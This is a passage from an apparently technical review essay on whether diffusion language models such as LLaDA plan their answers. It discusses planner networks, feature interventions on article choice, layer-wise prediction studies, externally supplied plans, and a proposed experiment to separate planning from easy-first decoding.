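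Kim and colleagues found a hint that the hidden states contain useful information before any text exists. They trained a small network (5 million parameters), called a planner, to predict whether a given set of starting positions would lead to a correct answer. The planner sees only LLaDA's final-layer hidden states at those positions. It scores 32 random sets, and the program starts with the highest-scoring one. The table shows accuracy in percent with 32 steps.

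| First positions | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 46.6 | 19.2 | 42.2 | 71.2 |
| Random | 52.6 | 17.6 | 30.1 | 48.3 |
| Chosen by the planner | 55.0 | 22.4 | 44.1 | 65.2 |

The planner beats random starts on all four tests, by 14 points or more on Countdown and Sudoku. But it uses learned position embeddings as well as hidden states, so it could have learned which parts of the canvas make good starting points for each task. The Sudoku and Countdown prompts include a worked example, which gives the answers a regular layout and would make those positions easy to learn. Comparing the planner with one trained on position numbers alone would show how much the hidden states add.

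### Confidence that depends on a plan

Someone who thinks the order shows a plan can accept that the decoder follows confidence and still ask where the confidence comes from. Suppose two blanks follow "Someone who handles financial records is", and an exact model assigns probability to three endings. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| an accountant | 0.60 |
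| a bookkeeper | 0.25 |
| an auditor | 0.15 |

The model gives "an" a probability of 0.75 and "accountant" a probability of 0.60, so the program commits "an" first. "An" scores this highly only because of the nouns that could follow it, even though the order looks like a typical case of an easy function word going before a content word. If the network reaches this score by representing "accountant", the early article reflects a plan for the noun. But the program would commit the words in the same order if the network had simply learned that "an" is common after sentences of this kind, which involves no plan.

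Hanna and Ameisen separated these possibilities in autoregressive Qwen-3 models. They found features (parts of the internal activity that each correspond to one concept) that represented the planned noun. Switching these features off where the model had correctly chosen "an" lowered the probability of "an", and multiplying their activity by five where the model had failed raised it. The effect was much weaker when they kept the rest of the network's features fixed, so the noun features act largely through intermediate features that promote the right article.

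The same intervention had almost no effect when the correct article was "a". The model chooses "a" by default because it is more common, and needs the noun only to choose "an". The commas, full stops and line breaks that diffusion models fill in early are also defaults. A diffusion model can be highly confident in them without planning, so evidence of a plan is more likely to be found among early tokens that are rare in their context.

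Even this short-range planning required a fairly large model. Only Qwen-3 models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an", while those with 4 and 8 billion had weaker versions of the same mechanism. On rhyming couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half of the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the rhyme shaped the words before it. LLaDA and Dream are smaller, with 8 and 7 billion parameters. They are trained to predict distant words directly, so they may plan better than autoregressive models of the same size, but these results give little reason to expect them to plan a whole answer.

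The stories about managers are a small test on LLaDA itself. Most of them gave the manager a different gender from the one LLaDA first predicted, so that prediction did not control the story. LLaDA could still form a plan later, or revise one as it fills in the text.

### Easy tokens across the layers of an autoregressive model

An autoregressive model fills positions in a fixed order, but it settles on some tokens sooner than others as it processes its input through a series of layers. Researchers can estimate what the model would predict if it stopped after each layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues did this for four models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026). After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75 percent of the top predictions, compared with about a third after the last layer. About 80 percent of those early predictions later changed.

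Determiners, prepositions and punctuation reached the top of the ranking in earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. Some of this lead is luck, because if the early layers predict "the" almost everywhere, they will be right whenever the final prediction is "the". In factual answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the ones after it.

An easy-first pattern can therefore arise in a model that always writes from left to right. This weakens the case for a plan wherever it rests on that pattern alone. But the comparison does not explain which words diffusion models fill in first, because their order is largely the reverse. LLaDA commits names before function words when the prompt contains the names, and in Lu's Wikipedia passages nouns settled before function words even without a prompt to copy from.

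An autoregressive model predicts a preposition from all the words to its left, and grammar often leaves few options. A masked diffusion model may have to predict the same preposition while the neighbouring words are still blank, and its top prediction can switch between "in" and "on" until they are filled in. Which tokens are easy to predict therefore depends on which words are visible, so the same principle of filling in easy tokens first can produce opposite orders.

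### Giving the model a plan from outside

If a diffusion model lacks a plan, supplying one should help. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger autoregressive model, write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem without seeing the correct answer. St Sauver then put the plan in the prompt, where it stayed visible throughout decoding. The table shows accuracy in percent for LLaDA-8B-Instruct and for LLaMA 3.1 8B, an autoregressive model of the same size.

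| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with plan | LLaMA | LLaMA with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| MATH500 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| Countdown | 19.1 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

St Sauver attributes the gains to better coordination. An autoregressive model can build each sentence on the previous one, while a diffusion model has to make distant parts of an answer fit together when most of the text is still blank. A fixed plan gives all positions the same reference point. LLaDA gained twice as much as LLaMA on GSM8K and ten times as much on HumanEval, which supports this explanation. A compressed version of LLaMA started slightly below LLaDA on GSM8K, at 73.2 percent, and gained 7.1 points against LLaDA's 11.6, so LLaDA's lower starting score than the full LLaMA's does not explain the whole difference.

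The other two tests don't show this advantage. LLaMA gained slightly more on MATH500. The Countdown scores are identical for both models with and without the plan, which is unlikely enough that it may be a reporting error. On Sudoku, plans made little difference with a 256-token canvas and lowered LLaDA's accuracy with a 128-token one.

LLaDA relied more on the plan's strategy than on its details. Plans with a wrong strategy lowered its GSM8K score by 16.3 points, while plans with altered numbers lowered it by only 1.1. The model's attention to the plan was 1.8 times an even share at the first step and fell to an even share as the answer filled up.

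These results show that LLaDA can use a plan written by a stronger model, but not that it lacks a plan of its own, because the outside plan also supplies the stronger model's analysis of the problem. LLaMA improved too, and its improvement isn't evidence that it had no plan before.

LLaDA's accuracy stayed about the same when it wrote a plan itself and then read it. If LLaDA formed good plans internally but lost them between steps, keeping them in the prompt should have helped. Its plans may have been too poor to be useful, which would fit with plans from smaller Llama models lowering accuracy by 1.6 to 6.8 points. St Sauver's experiments concern accuracy, not the order in which LLaDA commits to tokens. Recording that order with and without a plan would show whether having a plan changes it.

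Training can also make a diffusion model write down its plan. In *Planned Diffusion*, Israel, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the Dream base model on answers that a Gemini model had divided into independent parts. The trained model first writes a short outline from left to right, giving each part a topic of up to three words and an approximate length. The program then sets aside that many blanks for each part and fills in all the parts in parallel. This was 1.27 to 1.81 times as fast as autoregressive decoding, but the rate at which a judge preferred the answers fell by 0.87 to 5.4 percent.

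In *Planned Diffusion*, the model writes a plan in words before it generates the text. The plan fixes the text's layout, so the order in which the parts are filled does reflect a plan. But the model learned to do this from annotated examples. Ordinary low-confidence remasking has no explicit planning stage, and the success of *Planned Diffusion* is not evidence of a hidden one.

### A test that could separate the two readings

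A proposed test would begin by predicting the order from surface cues alone. At each step, let $z_i$ list four properties of blank $i$: how common its proposed token is, how far it is from the nearest visible token, whether the prompt contains the token, and whether the token is EOS. A standard choice model gives the probability that the program fills blank $i$ next as

$$P_i=\frac{e^{\beta\cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\cdot z_j}}$$

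where the sum runs over all remaining blanks, and the weights $\beta$ are fitted to recorded runs. The model's confidence must stay out of the list. The decoder ranks blanks by confidence, so including it would predict the order almost perfectly and explain nothing.

The remainder is the part of the order that these cues miss. It can be measured by $-\log P_i$ for each committed token, which is large when the program fills a blank that the cues had ranked low. To test whether tokens with a large remainder carry more information about the finished text, one could place each such token alone on a blank canvas, run the network once, and measure how much the token raises the probability of the distant words that the model eventually wrote. One would then compare these tokens with others of the same class that the program committed at the same step but that the cues did predict.

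A large remainder could still come from a surface cue missing from the list, such as a fixed phrase, so the next stage would change the tokens. After the model commits to a token early, the program would swap it for another plausible token of the same class and then continue as usual. Some later text will change under either reading, as the planted pronouns showed, so the effect should again be compared with that of swapping matched tokens. If swapping a token with a large remainder changes distant content much more than swapping a matched token does, the rest of the text depended on the early choice.

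Neither stage fully tests for a plan as defined, because both work with tokens on the canvas. Such a test has to change the model's hidden states while leaving the canvas alone. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) does this in autoregressive models by suppressing features that point to a later word. The model counts as planning if the later word disappears and the words before it also change. In a diffusion model, one could suppress the representation of "accountant" during the step at which the program would commit "an".

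| Experiment | If early tokens reflect a plan | If they reflect only easy prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the order to surface cues | Tokens with a large remainder help to predict distant content | They help no more than matched tokens |
| Swap an early token | Distant content changes more than for matched tokens | It changes about as much |
| Suppress a word that is still blank | The early token loses confidence or changes | The early token stays the same |

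In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, EOS tokens take up so many of the early steps that few content tokens remain to study, which would make the results less clear. A version trained with Rainbow Padding, or iLLaDA with a single large block, would avoid much of this problem without imposing a left-to-right order. The prompts should leave out the names that the answer needs, so that copying doesn't affect the order. The program should commit one token per step to avoid ties and use temperature zero to avoid random draws.
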